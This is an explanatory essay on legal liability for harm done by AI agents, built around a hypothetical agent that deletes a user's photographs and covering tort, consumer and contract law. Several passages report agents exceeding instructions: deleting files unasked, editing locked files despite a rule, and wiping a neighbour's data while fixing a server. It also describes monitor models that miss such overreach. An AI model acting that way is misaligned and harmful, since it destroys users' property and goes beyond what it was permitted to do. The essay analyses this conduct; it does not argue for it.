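A failure-to-warn claim requires proof that the company didn't adequately warn of a risk and that a proper warning would have prevented the loss. The *Garcia* court noted that under Florida law the claim fails if the customer never read the product's warning or already knew the danger. These rules can make it hard for someone like Davidov to win whether or not he read Anthropic's launch warning that Cowork could delete local files. He knew the risk if he read it, and if he didn't, the company will say that better wording wouldn't have helped.

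A claimant's best response to a warning is to argue that it was too vague or too easy to miss. "May delete files" is much less informative than "deleted files may not go to the Trash, so make a backup first", and a warning that appears when the user opens a folder of photographs is harder to miss than one in a launch post. The claimant would then say that they would have made a backup if the warning had been better. McGuireWoods thinks courts might also impose a continuing duty to warn on companies that keep updating their software. An agent's builder could easily meet this duty, since it can show every user a message the day it discovers a fault.

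Negligence applies whether the agent is a product or a service. The *Garcia* court decided whether the company owed a duty of care by asking whether it had created a foreseeable risk that it could control, and held that the allegations about releasing Character.AI were enough. A company that has published a system card describing its agent's overreach would find it hard to deny that the risk was foreseeable or that it could control it.

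Carelessness is harder to prove. Ryan Calo, a law professor interviewed by Axios, expects that claimants will have to show failures in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable AI safety practice. Frankfurt Kurnit expects the standard to rise, so deploying an agent with little oversight may seem reasonable today but careless in a few years. Useful evidence for Lena would include internal reports of earlier deletions, or a decision to release the agent without testing it on folders of personal files.

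A plaintiff may not need to know exactly what happened inside the model. Anat Lior, another law professor quoted by Axios, compares AI failures to a self-driving car running a red light, where a court can infer fault from the event itself. An agent that erases 15,000 photographs during a tidy-up is a good candidate for that inference, but one that adds a $7.99 delivery fee is not, because careful people can disagree about whether the request included the fee.

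A negligence claim about software can succeed with a jury. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, even though the court had thrown out the product liability claims. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says in its defence that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The builder of an agent that deletes a folder lacks that defence, because the agent caused the loss without anyone committing a crime.

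### The economic loss rule and deleted photographs

Fowler is unlikely to recover the $31.43 through any of these claims. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defence side, lists injury among the traditional limits on such cases. An important part of that limit is the economic loss rule, which generally stops people from recovering financial losses in tort unless there was injury to a person or damage to property other than the defective product. The usual justification is the same as for the EU directive's limit on financial losses.

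The amount doesn't matter here either, so the rule also blocks a claim for Heyneman's 24,000 francs. The rule has exceptions, mainly for fraud and certain special relationships, and it varies by state. In 2022 California's Supreme Court applied it to a homeowner's claim that his bank had carelessly handled his request to change his mortgage. Florida's Supreme Court limited the rule to product liability in 2013. A Florida consumer with an unwanted purchase might therefore do better by arguing that the agent is a service, although they would still have to persuade a court that the builder had a duty to protect their money.

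The rule does not apply to damage to "other property". Lena's photographs weren't part of the agent, and she had them before she installed it. *Saratoga Fishing v. J. M. Martinac* (1997) helps her somewhat. After a defective ship caught fire and sank, the US Supreme Court held that equipment the ship's first buyer had added was other property, so a later owner could claim for its loss in tort.

The main dispute is whether files are property that someone can damage. In 2007 New York's highest court allowed a claim for conversion, the wrongful taking of property, over electronic records because it saw no good reason to treat them differently from paper ones. But in 2003 a federal appeals court considered an insurance dispute over customers' claims that AOL's software had damaged their computers, and decided that data isn't "tangible property" under the policy. In 1995 another federal appeals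 court rejected a pharmacy's negligence claim over data lost by a faulty computer system, treating the loss as economic.

Neither of the unfavourable decisions fits Lena well. The insurance case depended on the wording of a policy. The pharmacy had bought its system to hold the data, so losing the data was arguably just the system failing to do its job. Some courts refuse tort claims for property damage that the buyer should have expected from a defective product, and a builder would argue that anyone who lets an agent organise files expects some risk to them. Courts developed that rule around businesses that negotiate contracts, and it seems harsh to apply it to family photographs, since nobody would call the loss purely economic if a cleaner had burned the prints.

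Suppose the San Francisco court agrees that the photographs are property. If Lena restores them from a free backup, she has little to claim, as in Germany. If a specialist recovers everything for $400, she can claim the $400. But she still has to prove that the agent was a defective product or that the builder was careless, without the help of the EU directive's presumptions. An American claimant can usually get the builder's logs through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, though few lawyers will fight for logs over a $400 claim.

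If 3,000 photographs are permanently lost, she might get more than she would in Germany. In *Mieske v. Bartell Drug* (1979), a shop in Washington state lost 32 reels of a couple's home movies. A jury awarded $7,500, and the state's highest court upheld the award because the films had a real value to their owners, even though nobody would have bought them. The court still excluded unusual sentimental value. A California court could follow that reasoning but wouldn't have to.

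Lena could also claim for the 600 wedding pictures, which the EU directive excludes, because American law has no general exclusion for files used for work. But the builder would argue that the economic loss rule should apply more strictly to business files.

### When the model developer answers for the agent

Lena's claim is simplest if one company made both the model and the agent, as with Cowork. If the builder bought the model from somebody else, the developer is a component supplier, like the maker of a car's brakes. *Garcia* sets out two ways in which such a supplier can be liable for the finished product:

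- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Garcia used this rule against Google. Character.AI's technology began at Google, and Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* describes how Google later licensed it, hired back key engineers and provided cloud services. The court said that building something on technology similar to Google's public research wouldn't make Google a supplier. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's computing power. These allegations, which had not yet been proved, were enough for the claim to survive the motion to dismiss.

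A developer might train a special version of its model for the builder of a desktop agent, help write the code that handles deletions, and agree that users don't need a confirmation prompt. If the missing prompt made the agent defective, the developer helped design that defect and could be liable even if its model worked as intended. A developer that sold access to its standard model, published instructions and never saw the agent could be liable only if the model itself was defective.

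The experiments on overreach suggest what evidence might separate these cases. Kimi K3 edited locked files despite a written rule that two other models obeyed, which points to a fault in the model. Its developer would be responsible for that fault however it sold access to the model. GLM-5 had a much worse record in OpenHands than in Claude Code, which points to a fault in the combination of model and agent software. A developer that had no part in combining them would have a good defence.

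Some cooperation is normal and shouldn't be enough to count as substantial participation in integrating a component. The *Garcia* court contrasted Google's alleged role with that of a company that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. Another court had found that the company did not substantially participate in integrating the seats. The *Garcia* court's reliance on Google's computing power is harder to apply. Most developers run their models on servers they own or rent, so if providing computing power counted as taking part in the design, nearly every sale of access to a model would count too. It makes more sense to read the decision as resting on the whole relationship that Garcia alleged.

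The court also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. This claim requires both actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help, and the judge thought it mattered that Google had tailored its services to one customer. A developer that publishes a system card knows that its model sometimes does more than it was asked, but it doesn't necessarily know that a particular builder has left out the confirmation prompt. It would know if the builder had said so in an email.

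### California's AB 316 and the liability bills

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, rules out an AI system's autonomy as a defence. It would help Lena against the model developer or the builder, but it also applies to her as a user. If the agent deleted her sister's files from a shared folder and her sister sued, Lena couldn't defend herself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own.

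Under AB 316, the claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that somebody else was at fault. A builder can't defend itself by saying that the agent decided to do it, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen that the agent would do it. The claimant can answer that argument with test results and earlier complaints.

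Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim, so Lena would not have to argue about whether her agent was a service. The bill's definition of harm, as introduced, includes financial injury, so it might cover the eggs. But scenarica reported in August 2026 that the bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee, so claimants can't rely on it.

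Other proposals from 2025 would do less for consumers. The federal RISE Act would give developers immunity from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their AI, provided the developers publish certain information about it. The Act wouldn't cover an agent that somebody uses at home. A Rhode Island bill proposed strict liability for some injuries to people who weren't using the AI system, so it might protect Lena's sister but not Lena.

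### Whether liability should depend on fault

The case for strict liability goes back to *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), which concerned an exploding bottle. Justice Roger Traynor of California's Supreme Court argued that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defective products even when nobody can prove carelessness, because they can anticipate dangers that the public can't, and can insure against the cost and spread it across their customers. The court adopted strict liability in 1963. Traynor's argument applies well to AI agents because the builder sees failures across all its users, while each user sees only their own.

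Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. The case for a fault-based rule is that a builder that tests thoroughly and adds sensible safeguards has done all that anyone could ask. Making such builders pay anyway could put a small one out of business after one large claim. It could also discourage useful features. A company might remove file deletion, for example, because it would pay for every bad deletion while its customers got most of the benefit of the good ones.

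Supporters of strict liability reply that it lets a company sell a risky feature as long as the company pays for the damage. Suppose a builder has 2 million users, and each year its agent destroys files belonging to 200 of them, who each spend $400 to recover them. Compensating all 200 would cost $80,000 a year, or four cents per user. If four cents makes the feature unprofitable, customers can't have valued it much. Fault-based liability also has a drawback, since someone with a $400 loss can rarely afford an expert to show that the testing was careless.

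Traynor's argument about insurance is weaker than it used to be. Scenarica reports that since January 2026 insurers have had standard clauses they can use to exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general business policies. A large developer can pay claims out of its own funds, but a start-up may be unable to buy the cover Traynor had in mind. That could limit who can afford to build agents, though leaving the loss with Lena doesn't insure it either.

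Strict liability for a bad design is also close to negligence. It still requires a defect, and courts applying the risk-utility test consider much the same question as in negligence, namely whether a better design was worth its cost. For permanent deletion, strict liability seems the better rule, because the builder controls the delete command and can usually make it reversible. It is much less attractive for tasks that depend on the user's taste, such as choosing a hotel.

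## How much responsibility falls on the user

Even if a court finds the agent that deleted Lena's photographs defective, the builder can argue that she was partly at fault. If the builder succeeds, she will recover less than her €400, and in some American states she might recover nothing. The argument also comes up outside court, where people who hear about a lost folder tend to ask what its owner was doing at the time.

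### The case for the user's share

Lena chose an agent that acts on her files over a chatbot that only suggests what to do, and she gave the agent access to the folder. If it showed her a prompt, she could have read it. She also benefits from the agent's autonomy because it spares her from going through 15,000 files herself. Someone who gains from delegating a job can fairly bear some of the risk.

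The user's most important choice is probably what the agent can access. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week test of agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to files, email and messaging. On a personal computer, OpenClaw can reach every local file and saved login by default. The researchers instead put each agent on a separate virtual machine, which let them choose what it could reach. An owner who did the same could keep family photographs out of the agent's reach. But few consumers know how to do this, and the program's makers chose the default.

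The user's responsibility also depends on what they already knew. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* compares the user to an airline pilot, who isn't to blame when the autopilot malfunctions but may be to blame for switching it on in conditions where it is known to make mistakes. By that standard, someone whose agent emptied the wrong folder last month is more responsible for a similar mistake now than someone using the agent for the first time.

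Excusing users too readily is also risky. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that people may rationalise a bad outcome by saying "the system decided", and may stop examining the system's recommendations.

Most of this assumes that Lena could have seen the deletion coming and stopped it. Research on people who supervise machines suggests that this is hard to do.

### What happens to people who supervise machines

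In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that better automation leaves people less prepared for its failures. She wrote about operators in process plants, such as chemical works. Designers automate a plant because they consider people unreliable, but they can't automate everything, so they leave the operator to watch for faults and take over when something goes wrong. People watching a display on which almost nothing happens lose attention within about half an hour. They also lose the skills they need to take over, because the machine does the routine work that kept them in practice. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can, the operator can't check them in time.

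The usual example is Air France flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, put the plane into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Lena doesn't need a pilot's skill to click "deny", but she may have much less time to react. An agent can delete a folder in under a second, while the pilots had about four minutes to work out what was happening.

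Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) explains why people check too little. It defines misuse as relying on automation more than one should, and disuse as ignoring or switching off automation that would have helped. Users learn to stop checking a machine that is nearly always right and to ignore an alarm that is nearly always wrong. Since both reactions are predictable, Parasuraman and Riley also held designers and managers responsible for automating work without considering how people would respond.

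The 1995 grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is a standard example of misuse. The ship's GPS antenna came loose soon after it left Bermuda, and the officers trusted the plotted position for more than a day, until the ship ran aground about 17 miles off course. The best-known case of disuse is a 1987 rail crash near Baltimore. A freight crew had taped over a warning whistle that annoyed them, then ran past a stop signal into the path of a passenger train, and 16 people died.

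A confirmation prompt is like an alarm that is nearly always false. A user who clicks through one is both ignoring the alarm and trusting the agent too much.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that after an accident, the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Control over a complex system is spread among designers, managers, software and operators, but people still look for one person who was in charge, and the operator is the easiest to see. Elish calls the operator's position a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs blame the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, protecting the technology and the company behind it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes her point that the autopilot on flight 447 hadn't malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so the pilot was the only part of the system left to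 blame. The paper gives a newer example of a nurse blamed for failing to catch a medical chatbot's bad recommendation.

People now most associate the idea with the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

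But Vasquez was not blameless. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and named her inattention as the probable cause, while also criticising Uber's safety culture. Elish's idea explains why she was the only one prosecuted, but it doesn't clear her of fault, and it wouldn't clear Lena either.

All these operators had training, and most were at work. Wang and colleagues point out that research on supervising automation dealt with trained people watching machines that did one fixed job, not with ordinary users giving open-ended tasks in plain language. If professionals struggle to pay attention when it is their job, it is hard to expect more of someone using an agent to tidy their desktop at home.

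### How often people approve what an agent asks

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

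A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 99 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, which suggests people do object when they have something substantial to read. However, they may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach.

To test whether users notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command (approving it did nothing). Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

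These numbers have several weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic doesn't say whether it planted the command at random times, and if it didn't, the people who had clicked through 50 prompts may simply have been the fastest clickers. The company also published the results to justify replacing prompts with its own automatic check. But even if people guarding their own files did three times as well, they would still miss most dangerous commands.

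This evidence makes it hard for a builder to rely on a user's click as approval. Doing what everyone else does isn't always reasonable. In 1932 an American court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, even though the industry had no general custom of carrying them. But those owners could have bought radios cheaply, and users have no similar way to extend their attention spans. A builder that knows its customers approve almost everything also can't treat each approval as a considered decision.

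The builder has a stronger argument against users who turn the prompts off, because switching off a safeguard is more deliberate than missing one prompt among dozens. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Claude Code users are mostly programmers, though, and are more likely than Lena to understand what they are switching off.

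Builders increasingly decide that users won't see an approval prompt. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. In this mode, a second AI model reviews each risky action and blocks the ones it judges dangerous. It stopped 89% of the planted commands, far more than the testers did. In a test, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. When the check fails, the user has had no chance to object, so the builder can't blame them for approving the action.

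### Whom people blame when an agent errs

Experiments on blame give mixed results, apparently because of how clearly people can see who did what. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), people read about a user who asked an AI to make money, and the AI chose to do it by hacking bank accounts. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. In another version, the user ordered the hacking, and people rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. An unrequested change is more like the first version, although deleting a folder is much less shocking than hacking bank accounts.

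Carro and Lagnado then added to the story a developer that had skipped its safety tests. Participants judged the user less harshly, even though the new version also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised. This suggests that people are less harsh on a user when reminded that a company built the product.

However, when people can't tell who made a mistake, they tend to hold the human more responsible if the other team member is an AI. In four studies reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), about 1,800 people read about a two-member bank team that had wrongly handled loan applications. They gave the human between 7 and 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was another person. The researchers attribute this to people seeing an AI as less free to choose. A clear record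 that the agent chose to delete the folder removes the doubt about who did it, so someone in Lena's position has a good reason to keep the log.

A court can't hold an AI system liable, so jurors who blame one have to shift that blame to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied who receives it, using 199 Americans as mock jurors. In one case, a restaurant owner asks an agent to fix his slow website. The agent finds the server full and, without asking, deletes old data, most of which belongs to a neighbour who shares the server. Jurors divided the fault among the neighbour, the restaurant owner, the company and the AI, then divided it again among only the first three.

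Across all four cases in the study, jurors assigned some blame to the AI in 97 decisions. In 73% of those, the victim's or the user's share rose when the AI was removed from the parties they could blame. One juror first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the same juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The 73% overstates the effect, because removing the AI raises the victim's or the user's share unless the company takes on all of the AI's share. Allowing for that, the figure was 27%.

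In the deleted data case, mock jurors gave the victim an average of 41% of the fault. This figure isn't typical, because he had set up the shared server, left the files unlabelled and ignored two emails recommending a free backup. It shows that people can be hard on someone who lost data after a warning. Unlike real jurors, though, the mock jurors didn't discuss the case with each other or hear from lawyers.

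Another experiment asked people how responsible they themselves felt. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone and choose how to handle emergencies, with an AI leaving them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. People with only one action felt less responsible when the drone crashed, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone.

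Faas and colleagues argue that a "pseudo-choice" can't make someone responsible. An "allow" or "deny" prompt offers a real choice if it shows the user that the agent is about to delete their photographs permanently, but it is much closer to a pseudo-choice if it shows them a line of code they can't read.

### Whether anyone is responsible at all

If the user couldn't have prevented the deletion and the developer didn't foresee it, perhaps nobody is to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour. A machine that learns can change its behaviour in ways its maker never specified and its operator can't predict, so he thought it would be unjust to blame either of them. The best-known application of this idea is Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots*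 (2007), which argues that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous weapon.

One reply is that people should build and use such systems only under meaningful human control, an idea that also comes from the debate about weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it. The system has to respond to the reasons that matter to the people involved, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. An agent that deletes photographs its owner wanted to keep fails the first condition. Lena doesn't understand how her agent decides what to delete, so anyone who meets the second condition probably works for the builder.

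Other philosophers blame the developer and therefore deny that there is a responsibility gap. *Mele's Digital Zygote* describes their argument that developers control how they design and train a system, so they are negligent if they don't guard against foreseeable harm. The paper objects that this argument depends on the harm being foreseeable, but the behaviour of these systems seems unforeseeable.

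That objection isn't very strong for unrequested changes, because developers' own reports of overreach show that they can foresee this kind of accident, even if nobody could have predicted the loss of Lena's folder. If a careful builder met every reasonable standard and the agent still did something nobody had seen before, there might be nobody to blame. The builder could still be liable, though, because a strict liability claim doesn't depend on carelessness.

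### How the user's fault reduces a claim

Under Article 13 of the EU directive, a court can reduce or refuse compensation if both the defect and the injured person's fault caused the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who carelessly fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. The directive doesn't set percentages, so national law governs the division. German courts look mainly at how much each side contributed to the loss, and they have cut the claims of businesses that kept no backups, though doing the same to a family would be harsher.

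A claim can be reduced only for the fault of the injured person or of someone they are responsible for. If Lena's husband had given the agent the task and ignored a warning, his carelessness wouldn't normally reduce her claim for her photographs. The builder could only try to recover part of the money from him afterwards, if national law allowed it.

Nguyen and colleagues summarise several rules that American states use when a victim is partly at fault. Under pure comparative negligence, which California adopted in 1975, a court reduces the damages by the victim's percentage of fault. Many states do the same but award nothing once the victim's share reaches a threshold, usually 50% or 51%. Under contributory negligence, which Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C. still use, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing in an ordinary negligence claim.

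Users can fare better under strict liability. Under the 1965 Restatement of Torts, a victim's failure to discover a defect, or to guard against the possibility of one, is no defence. Not all states follow this rule, but where they do, a user who merely failed to suspect the agent should not lose any compensation.

### A €400 loss on three sets of facts

Suppose again that a specialist charges Lena €400 to recover her photographs, and that a court has found the agent defective. The percentages are illustrative, and no court has yet decided a case like this. The American columns assume a $400 loss and a negligence claim.

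| What happened | Lena's share (illustration) | Hamburg | California | State with a 50% bar | Contributory negligence state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She ignored a specific warning | 50% | €200 | $200 | $0 | $0 |
| She clicked through the fortieth identical prompt | 10% | €360 | $360 | $360 | $0 |
| She never saw a prompt | 0% | €400 | $400 | $400 | $400 |

In the first version, the agent stops and tells Lena, "I am about to permanently delete 15,000 photographs. You have no backup. Continue?" She is in a hurry and clicks yes. She knew what would happen and could easily have prevented it. A court might put her share of the responsibility above 50%, or decide that she had authorised the deletion, which would end the case before anyone considered her fault. Her share is smaller than it would otherwise be because she had only asked for a tidy desktop, and the builder could have made the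 agent move the files to the Trash instead.

In the second version, the agent has asked "Allow changes to files?" 39 times while renaming documents. The fortieth prompt has the same wording but is for the deletion. Lena could have opened the details, so her share isn't obviously zero. But the builder wrote a prompt that made a dangerous action look like the 39 safe ones before it, and in Anthropic's experiment most testers missed an openly dangerous command even early in a session. If the fortieth prompt had named the folder and included the words "permanently delete", 25% might be a fairer share for Lena.

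In the third version, Lena used the agent as the builder intended, in its default mode, and it deleted the folder without asking. People who buy an agent to organise their files don't generally expect it to destroy them, which weakens any argument the builder might make that she should have kept a backup. If she had switched off the prompts herself after a clear explanation of the risk, it would be easier to defend assigning her 20% or 30% of the responsibility.

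A state's fault threshold can affect the outcome more than the facts do. In a state with a 50% bar, Lena would get $204 if she were 49% at fault and nothing if she were 50% at fault. After learning about that rule, one of the mock jurors lowered a victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

### Self-driving cars as a model

British law has dealt with a similar problem in self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car becomes a "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself. Prosecutors can't charge that person with offences arising from the way the car drives, such as speeding. The user-in-charge still has some duties of a driver, such as having insurance, and must take over if the car issues a "transition demand", a clear request that leaves enough time to respond. A company behind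 the system answers to the regulator for how the car drives. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

The Act also prevents companies from telling consumers that they don't need to watch the road and then blaming them for not watching it. A car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, and marketing an unauthorised car to consumers as self-driving is an offence.

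A similar rule for agents would protect users from blame for what an agent does in a mode the builder sells as unattended. Users would still be responsible for their instructions, for knowingly switching off safeguards, and for ignoring a clear warning that gave them time to act. Lena would keep her whole claim in the third version and nearly all of it in the second, but not in the first.

The rule that protects users of self-driving cars is harder to apply to desktop agents. A regulator has to authorise a self-driving car before its user gets any protection, but nobody certifies that an agent is safe to work on a folder unsupervised. Driving also has public rules, while the right way to organise a desktop depends on what its owner wants, so the user's instructions matter much more.

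Under a 2018 Act, when a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays for injuries and damage and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. This doesn't cover property in the custody of the person in charge of the car. That exception is small on the road, where the main worry is harm to people. The same exception for desktop agents would exclude most losses, since the files an agent deletes usually belong to the person using it.

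An AI agent can hand back control much more easily than a self-driving car can. A car travelling at 70 miles an hour has to do something if its user doesn't respond, and stopping on a motorway is dangerous. An agent about to delete a folder can leave it alone until its user comes back from dinner.

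## How contracts move the loss between user, builder and developer

Lena accepted a contract when she signed up for her agent. If the builder rents its model from a developer, it accepted a contract too. In each case the seller wrote terms that leave most of the risk with the customer. Consumer law takes much of that risk off Lena, but it doesn't protect the builder, which can end up owing her money that it can't recover from the developer.

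### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for the actions that its "dots" and other agentic features take on their behalf, including transactions. Users must also supervise the agents as closely as the task requires and promptly report payment errors to their bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates these duties to 30 September 2026, long after the incident with Fowler's eggs. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) give users the same responsibility as the company's help page does, and have them acknowledge that Claude's actions may not "operate as you intended".

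"Responsible" here could mean only that the user has to deal with the shop and the bank, which is mostly true anyway. It could also mean that the user gives up any complaint against OpenAI about an order nobody asked for. The first reading seems better, because the section doesn't mention claims against OpenAI, and the company limits those elsewhere. Courts in California and the EU also tend to resolve real ambiguities in standard terms against the company that wrote them.

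OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) contain that limit. The company owes a US customer at most $100 or what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Other companies have similar caps. In April 2026 Loyal Agents, a research project, compared the consumer terms for ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. All four left most of the risk with the user, and paying for a subscription made no material difference.

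| US consumer terms | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2026 (agent section: November) | October 2025 | May 2024 |
| Who answers for the agent's actions | User | User | User, for activity on their account |
| Warranty | None; service "as is" | None; service "as is" | Service "as is" |
| Cap (whichever is greater) | 12 months' payments or $100 | 6 months' payments or $100 | 12 months' payments or $200 |
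| Must the user cover claims against the company? | Only if a business | Yes | Only if a business |
| Disputes | Arbitration, no class actions | San Francisco courts | California courts |

These caps wouldn't affect a claim for $31.43, but they would limit someone who had paid Anthropic $20 a month to recovering at most $120 of a $400 bill for restoring files. Read literally, Anthropic's terms give that customer nothing, because they also exclude liability for direct losses. The cap matters only if a court refuses to enforce that exclusion.

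A liability cap generally binds only the people who agreed to it. If Davidov and his wife had lost their photographs for good, she could have argued that she never accepted Anthropic's terms. But those terms also include an indemnity, which requires the user to cover claims against Anthropic that relate to their use of the service. Anthropic could therefore have tried to pass her claim back to her husband. It would probably have struggled, since California courts expect very clear wording before they make one party pay for another's negligence.

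### Which clauses hold against a consumer

Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides. The directive's list of suspect terms includes those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the company performs badly.

The European edition of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, from September 2025, caps liability at six months' payments or €100, except where the law forbids a limit. The cap can't reduce Lena's €400 claim for her photographs, because the product liability directive bans such limits. A claim over unwanted eggs falls outside that directive, so the cap would have to pass the fairness test. If a court found the cap too low to be fair, the company would normally be left without one, because the court would have to ignore it and couldn't substitute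 a fairer figure, as the EU's Court of Justice decided in a Spanish case in 2012.

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, by contrast, keep the $100 cap for business use only. Consumers get a promise of reasonable skill and care, and can sue in their local courts. The section on agents still applies to them, but neither it nor an "as is" clause can take away their remedies for a faulty service under the Digital Content Directive.

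An unenforceable clause can still deter customers from claiming, because few know that it doesn't bind them. Birhane (2026) analysed the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's perspective and raised new concerns about how those terms treat responsibility and liability.

In the UK edition of its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Anthropic accepts liability for foreseeable loss, up to six months' payments or £100. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives British consumers a claim when digital content damages their device or their other files and reasonable care would have prevented it. A downloaded agent that wipes a folder fits that description well. Anthropic can limit this claim only if the limit is fair, and £100 looks low for the loss of a family's photographs.

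American courts enforce much more. California law governs the US terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its courts can reject a term as unconscionable if it is unfair both in how the customer accepted it and in what it says. Terms that nobody can negotiate usually meet the first condition to some degree. The second is harder to meet, because a judge may think it reasonable for a company charging $20 a month to limit what it owes. California also refuses to enforce clauses that excuse fraud or wilful injury, but an accidental deletion is neither. Its Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that this rule covers caps on damages.

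Arbitration clauses are even harder to escape. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California rule against many class-action waivers. OpenAI lets customers opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account, and Perplexity's terms also include an opt-out, according to ConductAtlas. Few people will opt out, but offering the choice helps the company because a court is less likely to call a term oppressive if customers could have refused it.

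OpenAI also groups similar claims into batches of up to 50, with one set of fees for each batch. In the earlier example of mass arbitration, that would cut the cost of opening 2,000 cases from $1 million to $20,000. Customers can still go to small claims court, which suits a $400 loss better than arbitration, but the cap applies there too.

### What builders agree to

The EU's unfair-terms directive protects only people acting outside their business. Between companies, courts mostly assume that each side can read a contract, bargain over it or buy elsewhere. Some countries, notably Germany, also regulate standard terms between businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic choose Irish law for their contracts with European builders and California law for the rest.

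In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI promises business customers that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which took effect in June 2025 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, contain no promise about quality.

| Business terms | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the output is suitable | Builder | Builder, including whether a person should review it |
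| Warranty of quality | Service matches its documentation | None |
| Cap | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees |
| Developer covers claims against the builder | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
| Builder covers claims against the developer | Those related to its app, its content or misuse | Those related to its inputs or prohibited use |
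| Disputes | Arbitration | Arbitration |

ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows that a version dated January 2026 keeps the 12-month cap, the exclusion of lost profits and compulsory arbitration.

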